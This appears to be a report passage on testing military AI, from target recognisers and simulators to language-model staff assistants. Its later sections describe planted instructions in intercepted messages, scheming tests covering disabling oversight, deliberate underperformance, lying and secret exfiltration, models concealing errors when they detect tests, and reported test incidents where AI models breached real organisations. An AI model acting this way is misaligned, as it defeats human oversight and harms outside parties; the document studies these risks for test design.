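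Delay is also a cost of testing. If the first test takes a month, and the vehicles that units fail to find in that time are worth $3 million, the expected loss with the test rises from $4.8 million to $7.8 million, which is still less than the $10 million expected without it. If the delay cost more than $5.2 million, fielding without the test would be better. For a defect costing $500 million, that threshold is $77 million. A limited trial reduces both the cost of delay and the cost of defects. Much of the dispute over speed is about these two costs, though the people involved seldom put figures on them.

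*Experimental Design for Operational Utility* (2023), research sponsored by the Pentagon's operational test office, extends this reasoning to a long series of tests by working backwards. After the last permitted test, the team can only accept or reject the system, so the better choice is easy to find for every possible set of results. One test earlier, the team can also continue testing, and it can calculate the value of another test from the choices it would make afterward. The team repeats this step until it reaches the first test.

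The paper's example is a weapon that either hits or misses and can be tested at most 100 times. After 5 hits and 20 misses, the method recommends rejecting it immediately. After 70 hits and 5 misses, the recommendation depends on how the team values the system. Two of the paper's three ways of valuing it lead to acceptance. The third places extra value on knowing the hit rate precisely, so it leads to further testing as long as tests are cheap.

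One of the schemes imitates an all-or-nothing pass mark. The weapon is worth 20 units if the team is at least 95 per cent sure that the weapon's hit rate exceeds 0.8, and minus 10 otherwise. When the cost of a test rose tenfold, the recommended amount of testing fell sharply under the other two schemes but only slightly under this one. It still favoured testing weapons that would need dozens of hits in a row to pass, because a small chance of such a large gain justified the cost. The invented recogniser's pass mark of 0.85 could have the same effect. A recall of 0.851 is hardly more useful than 0.849, yet a programme might spend months trying to tell them apart. To avoid this, the commander can say in advance what recalls of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 would each be worth.

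Assigning those values is difficult, and according to the paper, testers would need new ways to elicit them from the people concerned. Cost data are poor too. Wojton and colleagues found that the Pentagon had no standard way to account for the cost of testing, and that case studies often described its benefits only in words. A software company has an easier job because its accounts record the costs it needs to compare, while nobody's accounts record the value of finding one more enemy truck. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, for example, compares the cost of each round of fuzzing with the cost of responding to a vulnerability that fuzzing could have prevented.

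### Signs of a false plateau

A team may find nothing new for weeks because the system is sound, or because the test method has found everything it can. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach. Similarly, a team that keeps photographing the same forty trucks on the same range will eventually stop finding new failure modes. The Good-Turing estimate will then fall towards zero, even if the recogniser would fail on the first truck at another site.

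Discovery can also speed up again after slowing down. Böhme and Falk noticed an unexpected increase in the code reached in libxml2, a library for reading XML files. They kept fuzzing it for three months and found two distinct phases of steady growth. A tester who extrapolated from the first phase would have underestimated how much was left to discover.

Such projections are harder when a search learns from its results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias, in which the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search although the basic statistics assume it stays fixed. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be why existing methods tend to underestimate how much code a fuzzer could still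 reach.

One proposed remedy is to trust the estimates only once the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In February 2026, before running the experiments, researchers published a plan to test this rule. The rule has a mathematical proof for items that are all equally common, but failure modes rarely are. A hundred modes that each affect one image in a million would hardly change either count in a test of 500 images.

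A better check is to change the test method. If the team has been testing random images, it can give a red team a week with the recogniser, or fly at a site nobody has used before. Several new failure modes in the first few days would show that the old method had stopped finding failures even though some remained.

The team can also compare the findings of two groups that work separately. Suppose one group finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second group found a quarter of the first group's modes, so if it also found a quarter of all the modes, there are about 60. Together the groups have found 30, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The 2023 analysis of undiscovered vulnerabilities rejects the method for fuzzing, partly because the two searches are not independent. Both groups tend to find the easy failures,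 which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep testing, though a small one only weakly supports stopping.

Developers can check whether their tests find defects by planting one. They could train a copy of the recogniser to ignore any truck with an open tailgate, and give it to testers who know only that something may be wrong. If the usual tests don't expose the defect, finding nothing new in the real recogniser is very weak evidence that it has no undiscovered defects.

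## Moving from simulation to field trials with operators

A computer can fly a simulated drone through millions of situations only because its programmers have simplified the world. A live exercise is far more realistic, but it covers few situations and costs much more. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore recommends alternating between the two. Testers would run many simulations to find which conditions to test in live exercises, then use the results to correct the simulations.

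### Six stages of increasing realism

For the invented recogniser, the stages might be:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it hides | Result that should send the programme back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Errors on stored images, condition by condition | Faults in the camera, radio link and display | Recall below the pass mark in any required condition |
| Model inside the system | Faults where the model meets other software | How errors build up over a whole mission | A lower score than the model got alone on the same images |
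| Simulation | Failures over thousands of missions, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator's designers left out | Unsafe behaviour, or failure in conditions the unit will often meet |
| Hardware in the loop | Late answers, overheating, lost data | Real light, weather and vibration | Answers that arrive too late or differ from those in simulation |
| Instrumented range | Performance with real sensors over real ground | Rare failures, unfamiliar places, a real enemy | Live results that the simulator did not predict |
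| Small user trial | What ordinary operators do with the system | Rare failures and the effects of use at scale | A unit that does its job no better than before |

A programme that fails a stage should return to the stage where the fault arose, which may be more than one stage earlier. Suppose the recogniser has a recall of 0.91 on stored images but 0.83 when the same images first pass through the drone's compression software. The developers can either compress the images less or retrain the model on compressed ones. If they retrain it, they have to repeat the tests of the model alone.

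Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the system's real computer to a simulated world that runs at normal speed. It can reveal delays that would not appear when testing stored images on a fast desktop computer. Suppose the recogniser runs on a drone that takes one picture a second, but the drone's processor needs 1.2 seconds for each. After ten minutes it has processed 500 of 600 pictures, so a flag on the newest will arrive two minutes late. In that time, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will have driven more than a kilometre and a half.

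Ordinary simulation can hide the same fault because it usually runs faster than real time. On one computer, 10,000 half-hour missions would take about 208 days in real time but 50 hours at a hundred times that speed. The Department of Defense warns that some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation makes the test less realistic.

An instrumented range records where every vehicle was, so the team can count the ones the recogniser missed. Live tests are too expensive to run in conditions where the result is already clear. If the recogniser passes every time in 1,500 of 2,000 simulated conditions, fails every time in 400 and gives mixed results in 100, the team should fly mainly in those 100. It should also fly in a few of the others, chosen at random, in case the simulator is wrong about them.

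Some tests mix real and simulated parts. The Pentagon calls real people using real equipment "live", real people using simulated equipment "virtual", and simulated people using simulated equipment "constructive". For example, a real drone can dodge simulated missiles over an empty range, which is much safer than firing real ones. Testers can also put the software in a cheaper aircraft first. The guidebook suggests starting with something as simple as a foam model aeroplane, then moving to a small military drone and a modified fighter before the intended aircraft. Each stand-in handles differently from the final aircraft, so a fault that depends on handling may not appear until the last step.

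A small user trial can reveal obstacles that have nothing to do with accuracy. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, describes an experimental rifle scope for US Marines that solved some real problems but needed batteries. Marines would have had to carry spares to use their rifles, which ruled it out. Miller, an engineer at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the government, also cites a review of 17 technologies that transformed military operations, all of which required changes in such things as training and organisation. The review covered only successes, so it can't show that such changes are enough, but it is a good reason to use a trial to look for the changes a new system would need.

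### Checking a simulator against live results

To validate a simulator, the team compares its predictions with what happens in live tests. It should write the predictions down before flying, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the results and then claim that it predicted them. Suppose the team simulates thousands of images in each of four conditions, then photographs 100 real vehicles in each:

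| Conditions | Simulated recall | Live recall | Live minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Woodland, clear | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Open ground, snow | 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.16 |
| Woodland, snow | 0.65 | 0.81 | +0.16 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.83 | −0.01 |

The averages almost agree because the two large errors cancel out. With 100 live images, the margin of error is roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, so the small gaps in clear weather could be due to chance, but the gaps in snow are too large for that. The team can cautiously use the simulator for clear weather but should not rely on it for snow until someone fixes it.

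One hundred images are too few to prove that the simulator is accurate in clear weather. To measure recall to within 3 percentage points, the team needs about 550 independent live images in each condition. A programme that flies only a few live tests will seldom find a statistically significant gap between simulated and live results, and may wrongly conclude that the simulator has been validated.

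The guidebook calls the difference between simulated and real performance the "reality gap". To find its cause, the team can recreate each live flight in the simulator, with the same route, sun and weather, and compare the recogniser's scores on matching real and simulated pictures. If the scores differ only where snow lies on a vehicle's roof, the simulator probably draws that snow badly. After fixing the simulator, the team reruns the large batches of simulated tests, since the fault affected the old results. It also needs new live flights to check the fix.

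CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. This would save money and let programmes pool their live data. But if a shared simulator renders snow poorly, every programme that uses it will have the same gap in its testing, so some independent live testing would still be necessary.

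### The X-62A

The dogfighting software mentioned earlier shows what can change between simulation and flight. When it won all five of its simulated dogfights in August 2020, its developers had not yet trained it to obey the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). It was therefore free to break rules that a real aircraft would have to follow.

In December 2022, four organisations each loaded their own program into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can set to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from simulation. DARPA had planned to fly a smaller aircraft first, and skipping that stage saved a year or more.

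By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes how the team reprogrammed the software almost daily. That month the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. It started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour, coming as close as 2,000 feet.

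Officials did not say who won. DARPA's programme manager told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such programs can be tested safely in air combat. By that standard the trials went well, since DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. This seems to conflict with what Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS study, describes: test pilots repeatedly cutting off the software's novel manoeuvres. Both could be true if the interruptions came in earlier flights. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the makers, describes a complaint from early flights that the software closed in too aggressively to fire its gun. Engineers then added the pilots' rule of thumb for closing speed to the software's training.

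The software changed so often that the flights give little evidence about how reliable any one version was. Even if all 21 flights had used the same version without a serious failure, the zero-failure formula would support only the claim that the failure rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. The changes were still worth making because the team was learning how to improve the software.

The aircraft's safety system could cut off a program that misbehaved, so the team could update the software and fly again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If testers have validated an onboard monitor of this kind, the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the software that the monitor supervises. A test team should still record every intervention as a failure of the software, or a good monitor will make a bad program look reliable. The flights continued in 2026,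 when the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled interceptions of a piloted T-38 jet over eight flights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports.

### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's drone-boat trials in 2025 had several failures. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California that July, and a second boat hit its side and went over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported that in another exercise, in May, more than a dozen boats using software from Anduril, a defence company, rejected their instructions and stopped.

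Anduril replied that trials are meant to find failures. They are, and a boat that stops on a test range does much less harm than one that stops in a war. But sea trials are an expensive and dangerous way to find faults that a cheaper test could have caught. Reuters attributed the incidents partly to communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is designed to find that kind of fault, though it can't reproduce every wave or lost signal. To judge Anduril's reply, an outsider would need to know whether the boats had passed such a test and whether the same failures came back after repairs.

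CNAS wants the Pentagon to revise its test-safety rules because losing an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger a crew. Revised rules could speed up testing and let testers take more risks with the machines. The captain's accident shows that the rules must still protect people nearby.

### Testing people and AI together

A system can pass every technical test and still make its operators worse at their job. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has focused on the machine's performance and reliability rather than on how it works with its operators. To test both, testers compare how people perform alone, how the AI performs alone, and how they perform together.

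For the invented recogniser, twelve analysts could each examine some images unaided and others with the recogniser's advice. The two sets must be equally difficult, and half the analysts should start with advice and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both results equally. The number of analysts matters as much as the number of images. If only three analysts take part, the team will still know little about the rest of the unit, even if each examines 1,000 images.

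Suppose that analysts alone label 870 of 1,000 images correctly, and the team tries two versions of the recogniser:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 850 | 900 |
| Correct advice that analysts accept | 816 | 882 |
| Wrong advice | 150 | 100 |
| Wrong advice that analysts reject | 120 | 10 |
| Images the team labels correctly | 936 | 892 |

There are only two labels, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. If a is the AI's accuracy, c the share of correct advice that analysts accept and r the share of wrong advice that they reject, then

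team accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × r

Version B is more accurate than version A, but analysts perform worse with it. They do slightly worse than B alone because they overrule it 18 times when it is right and only 10 times when it is wrong. To match the team using A, they would have to catch 54 of B's 100 errors.

There are two likely reasons why the analysts catch so few. B may fail mostly on images that also fool people, such as trucks under netting. Or the analysts may over-trust B, and have stopped checking because it is usually right. To find out, the team can show the same 100 images to other analysts without any advice. If these analysts label 60 correctly, B's advice is making analysts less accurate, and training or a different display might help. If they label only 12 correctly, the images are hard, and telling analysts to be more careful will help little.

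The advice in the test also has to be wrong about as often as it will be in the field. If one piece of advice in five is wrong, the analysts will soon learn to check everything, but the same people may stop checking in service, where perhaps one in fifty is wrong. A realistic error rate requires a longer test, because the team still needs enough errors to measure how many the analysts catch.

The commander may care about speed as well as accuracy. If analysts take 15 seconds per image with version A and 6 with version B, they need about 4.2 hours for 1,000 images with A and 1.7 hours with B. A commander who needs a rough map before noon might sensibly choose B.

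The team should also measure workload, because overloaded people tend to accept whatever the machine suggests. Operators can rate their own workload. With a ten-point scale reproduced in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), pilots first say whether they could complete the task and whether the workload was tolerable, then rate how much spare capacity they had. The team can also give analysts a second job, such as answering radio calls, and count the calls they miss. In DARPA's dogfighting programme, researchers put sensors in the cockpits of training jets to measure pilots' physical reactions for clues about whether they trusted the software. Such signals are difficult to interpret, because a hard turn also raises a pilot's heart rate.

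What to test depends on the operator's role. If a person must approve each action, the Department of Defense wants testers to check that the display gives enough information for a real decision. If a person only supervises, testers need to measure whether the system notices anomalies and whether the person can respond to its alerts. For example, someone who needs five seconds to understand an alert can't act on one that arrives two seconds before a collision.

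### The Patriot shootdowns

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, described earlier, show that trusting a system too much can lead operators to fire on friendly aircraft. Britain's official inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

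Testers could have included each of these conditions in a test. They could have had a friendly aircraft fly a course that the software tended to misread, with its identification equipment switched off, while a crew with a minute to decide watched the usual display. They would have counted how often crews rejected the wrong classification. If hardly any did, the remedy might have been better training, or a display that showed why the system had classified the aircraft as a missile.

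The mix of targets mattered too. The Pentagon's task force noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so the batteries had a vast number of chances to misidentify a friend. A test made up mainly of incoming missiles would have rewarded crews for firing quickly and seldom punished them for firing at the wrong thing. A better test might not have saved the three aircrew, since the Pentagon would also have had to act on the results.

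### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and military staff worked on the same planning problems. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After only two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as the people.

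Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives a more cautious account from Robert Claude, an Air Force general. He said the software was roughly 400 times as fast as people, but that not all of its plans would work. In one case, 70 per cent of a program's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. That is useful to learn from an early trial, but the adjusted program would need a new test to confirm the improvement.

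Producing plans faster also shifts work to whoever checks them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 would be unusable, and a commander who spent 30 seconds on each plan would need two and a half hours to review all 300. A smaller number of good plans might be more useful.

The third experiment had more impressive results. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 per cent of these were viable, compared with 97 per cent of the best program's. The software was "up to 90%" faster, and its makers' programs could produce a plan in under a minute. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the officer in charge said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented facts).

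These figures compare the best of several programs with typical human performance. Some of the best program's lead may be luck, as with the best of the 20 recogniser versions, and the best human team presumably scored above 48 per cent. The two speeds also don't quite match, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves almost two minutes, so the Air Force may have been describing different tasks. The gap between 48 and 97 per cent is still too large to dismiss on these grounds, if the judges applied the same standard to both.

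The experiments were about people and machines working together, but these numbers compare people alone with machines alone. They don't measure whether staff choose well from the machine's plans or notice the 3 per cent that would fail. To test that, the Air Force could give a third group of staff the same problems along with the software's plans, including some with planted errors. Judges who did not know where each plan came from would then score all three groups, and time spent checking the software's plans would count as planning time.

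## Testing language models and AI agents for command and staff work

The invented recogniser has one task, takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers, so a tester can count its mistakes. A language model generates text in response to text and has no single task. The headquarters that uses the recogniser might also get a staff assistant built on a language model. In one morning, officers could ask it to summarise forty patrol reports, plan a fuel convoy and draft a message to an allied unit. The assistant is an agent, meaning it pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as databases, maps and email.

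A pass mark like a recall of 0.85 has no obvious equivalent for staff work like planning a convoy, because a good plan can take many forms and competent officers may disagree about which is best. Testers also can't list the inputs in advance, because officers can type anything and part of what the assistant reads depends on which databases it chooses to search. The assistant can also follow instructions contained in a document it retrieves, so an enemy who knew that it read intercepted messages could plant an instruction in one.

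Mistakes also build up over many steps. If a convoy plan takes 20 steps and the assistant gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it will get all 20 right only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). That figure assumes the steps are independent, but each step depends on the output of the one before, so testing the steps separately doesn't give the success rate of the whole task.

Finally, developers replace these models every few months, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new ones leaves little time to test each version.

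### Ten claims about agents in command and control

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions these practices make about the system under test. One is that repeated trials all come from the same stable process. They argue that all eight hold less well for AI agents.

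They think testers should build an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why evidence from a test applies to the system in service. For agents, they consider the argument the weak part. A team may have thousands of good results, but the agent in service may have different tools, memories and partners from the one it tested. They therefore break the broad claim that a system works into ten narrower ones and look for methods to support each:

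| What testers must show | Methods matched to it |
|---|---|
| The agent has a stated role and limits | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of missions |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right | Scoring of each recorded step; rules about the order of actions |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | A checker between the model and its tools; formal proof |
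| Testers can distinguish a change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs; monitoring of tool use |
| Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs, altered memories |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information, in time | Tests of deletion and rollback; comparison with a frozen copy |
| Confidence in single agents also holds for the team | Tests and red-teaming of the whole team |
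| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately garbled messages; standard forms for handing over tasks |
| Testers can trace a team's failure to its origin | Faults planted where one agent hands work to another |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Long-term monitoring of the team's behaviour |

### Limits on the mission and on each action

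The first claim requires an operating envelope that sets limits on both the mission and the agent's behaviour. The envelope might allow the invented assistant to plan road moves of up to 40 vehicles inside the brigade's area, using four named databases, for an officer to approve, and bar it from sending orders itself. Testers can then sample scenarios within those limits and report how much of the range they covered. Makers of self-driving cars do this with types of road, weather and speed. Richard and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer easily, because testers can state driving conditions fairly well in advance, while military operations against an active enemy are much harder to specify.

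The envelope also has to limit the agent's authority. In one of their scenarios, a system that reallocates units proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted cases by type would label both "unit reassignment" and might test only the first. To separate them, the envelope has to specify which reassignments need a commander's approval.

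An assistant can also reach an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way. For example, it might plan a sound convoy route but upload it to a civilian map service to check the distance. The assistant would pass a test that scored only the route. Testers therefore record every step and check the record against rules, such as a requirement to look up a bridge's weight limit before choosing a route across it. Such rules still work when the assistant words its plan differently each time.

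Reading thousands of these records takes a long time, so some developers have a second language model judge them. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark with expert labels on which no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use model judges to explore and sort records, but think they are poorly suited to certifying a system.

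Software can enforce some limits. A checker placed between the model and its tools can block every message that no officer has approved, whatever text the model generates. Testers can attack the checker and may be able to prove properties of the policy it enforces. But a goal such as "do not leave the main force exposed" is too vague to enforce, or to prove that a system meets it, because nobody has an exact definition of "exposed".

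### Behaviour that changes without an update

Suppose the assistant plans the same convoy 20 times from the same starting memory, and officers accept 14 of the plans. A month later, they accept 10 out of 20. Acceptance has fallen from 70 to 50 per cent, but the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so this could easily be chance. With 200 runs each time, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same fall would be convincing. Small tests of agents are often too noisy to support their conclusions. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

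An agent that keeps notes between sessions can change even if nobody modifies its software. In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force through several watches. It stores its own inferences alongside the sensor reports, and an officer coming on duty can't tell them apart. Since the software version is still the one that testers approved, nothing prompts a new test.

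Testers can look for the cause of a change in an agent's decisions by replaying a recorded run with the original tool responses, altering one stored item at a time, and checking whether the decision changes. This requires a record of where each item came from, which few systems keep. Testers can also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of live requests. If its answers and those of the agent in service diverge over time, accumulated memory is a likely cause.

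Drift in an agent's priorities may be desirable, though, because they should change when the enemy moves. To an observer, this can look the same as the agent misinterpreting the commander's intent, and researchers have no standard measure for telling the two apart.

How an assistant handles corrections also needs testing. Suppose a report that a bridge is intact turns out to be wrong. Testers can enter the correction and time how long it takes to reach every summary and plan that relied on the report. If the assistant issues a plan every ten minutes and the correction takes half an hour, about three plans will send vehicles to a destroyed bridge.

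### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One might plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, while a fourth combines their work. Each plan can be valid by itself but assume a different timetable from the others, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the conflict. Models that are safe individually may also be unsafe in combination. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each produced unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The attacker had chosen the combination to cause harm, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military team would fail.

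Testers can plant a known error, such as a wrong fuel figure, in one agent's message and follow it through the team to see whether another agent catches it or passes it on as fact. Richard and colleagues recommend reassessing the whole team whenever it gains an agent or changes its structure. This could become expensive, because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of agents.

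They did not assess methods for showing that officers can supervise agents, because this requires experiments on people. They point out that a high approval rate is ambiguous, since it rises both when the system improves and when officers approve its suggestions out of habit. They suggest measuring how often officers reject recommendations and recording why.

Their study also has no experiments of its own. They inferred the weaknesses from public documents, supplemented by a dozen interviews, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these weaknesses. Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The ten claims are therefore more useful as questions for a test team than as ready methods.

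### Acceptable failure rates

In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) want agencies to test models for scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend while hiding those goals or its abilities. The tests would cover at least eight kinds of behaviour, including disabling oversight, deliberately underperforming in tests, lying, and secretly passing information to outsiders. They also want red teams to attack the controls around the model, in case these tests miss something.

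Before testing starts, an agency would set an acceptable failure rate for each behaviour and write it into the test and evaluation master plan. It would also specify the number of tests, the testers' experience and their access to the model. In a hypothetical example, the plan might allow no more than three cases of the model secretly passing on information in 3,000 tests. The same failure might be tolerable if testers had given the model a harmful goal and strongly pushed it to pursue that goal, but unacceptable if the model did it unprompted.

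Pistillo and Stix caution that acceptable failure rates are not strict thresholds, because the science is not yet close to identifying precise ones. They would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results, express them as a range, and make them stricter for sensitive uses such as warfighting. In the invented plan, finding four cases instead of three would be little basis for a decision, but finding forty would be a good reason to stop. Even if an agency set the limit at zero, 3,000 tests without a failure would be evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent in situations like those tested.

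The two draw on the experience of their employer, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming and could benefit if agencies adopted the idea. They acknowledge that scheming by current models may not pose imminent dangers and that researchers have observed it in controlled settings. Setting the rates in advance is still sensible, for the same reason as setting the recogniser's pass marks in advance.

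They suggest starting with low-stakes work on unclassified information, such as automating documents, and gradually moving to higher-stakes work. A weaker but trusted model could flag suspicious outputs. Testers would then record the situation, stop the agent, and run thousands of simulations of what the agent might have done next.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's evaluation system

The Pentagon needs a way to run such tests quickly on models from many companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. Companies may not develop them. DARPA (2026) observes that defence needs such as rigorous certification have no immediate commercial payoff and so are not private industry's main focus.

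On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, records what it does and scores the results. The unit's partner was the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness had to run on unclassified systems, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection.

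The request required the harness to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including the people's workload. The harness also had to simulate failing networks reproducibly. For the invented assistant, testers might cut off the fuel database halfway through a plan and check whether the assistant reports the gap or fills it with last week's figures. The harness had to attack models automatically with hostile prompts as well. Peck, writing for Military Times, quotes a requirement that it give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors".

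Companies could also propose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. ExecutiveGov reports that these had to resist gaming, distinguish different levels of performance and include baselines from open models. The baselines would help put scores in context, since a score of 80 per cent shows little advantage if an open model scores 79.

Companies had until 24 March to reply. No award seems to have been publicly reported by October 2026, though the unit may have made one without announcing it. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) had already described earlier work on the idea, connected with the Pentagon's operational test office. A working harness would make testing faster, but people would still have to decide what counts as a good convoy plan.

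### Regression tests for new versions

One obvious use for a harness is to compare a new model with the one it replaces. Suppose the invented assistant's developers switch to a newer language model, and the team runs both versions on the same 1,000 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 130 | 200 |
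| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 70 tasks and breaks 40, so the score rises from 80 to 83 per cent. The 40 broken tasks are one in twenty of those that officers had learned to rely on, and officers may no longer check them carefully. If they include converting map references, a convoy could drive to the wrong place, and better summaries elsewhere would not make up for it. The team should therefore read the list of broken tasks before it looks at the score, and name in advance any tasks that an update must not break.

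Some of the 40 tasks may not be broken. If the test includes 100 tasks that the assistant passes half the time, two runs of the same version will show roughly 25 apparent gains and 25 apparent losses. To check, the team can run each of the 40 tasks ten more times on both versions. If passes on a task fall from ten to one, the assistant has almost certainly got worse at it, but a fall from six to four may be chance. Richard and colleagues similarly want regression tests to allow for normal variation instead of requiring identical results.

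The comparison also has to cover the whole assistant, because new instructions, a different search tool or a change in stored memory can make it fail a task it used to complete, even when the language model stays the same.

### Questions seen in training, detected tests and leaky test environments

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions were in the training data, and the model gets 95 per cent of those right but only 60 per cent of the rest. Its overall score is 70.5 per cent, over ten points higher than its score on the questions it hadn't seen. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, testers often can't check for this leakage by comparing the benchmark with the training data. They can write new questions and keep them secret, but if the model runs on the vendor's computers, every test sends the vendor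 the questions.

In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, had advised testers to save some data for future use because they would almost certainly split training and test data wrongly the first time.

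Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model conceals errors in 20 of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Testers will see only about two cases in every 1,000 tests, a tenth of the real rate. Pistillo and Stix report that models have become more aware of being tested, so realistic traps are difficult to build and need continual updating. Using real requests from a headquarters might help, since artificial ones often have suspiciously tidy details, but testers still couldn't be sure that a model had failed to detect the test.

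A third danger is that the test environment isn't isolated from the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such failures in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Richard and colleagues regard these failures as symptoms of a wider problem, the largely ad hoc state of testing. Developers can't interpret the inner workings of their most capable models, so testers mainly watch how a model responds to chosen inputs. Some abilities and faults may therefore appear only after deployment.

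The July incidents involved hacking tasks, so they don't show how often a planning assistant would do something similar. But an assistant with a working email account could send a practice order to a real unit without any hacking. Testers should give the assistant dummy accounts on a separate network, and before connecting it, they should try to reach outside systems from that network. Poor isolation can also spoil the results, because an agent that reaches the scoring software may get a high score without doing the task.

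### Military use in 2026

The Pentagon bought and deployed such systems throughout 2026. According to Richard and colleagues, in June it launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding. This promise is about future testing, so a commander can't learn from it which tests were done before the first use or what the results were.

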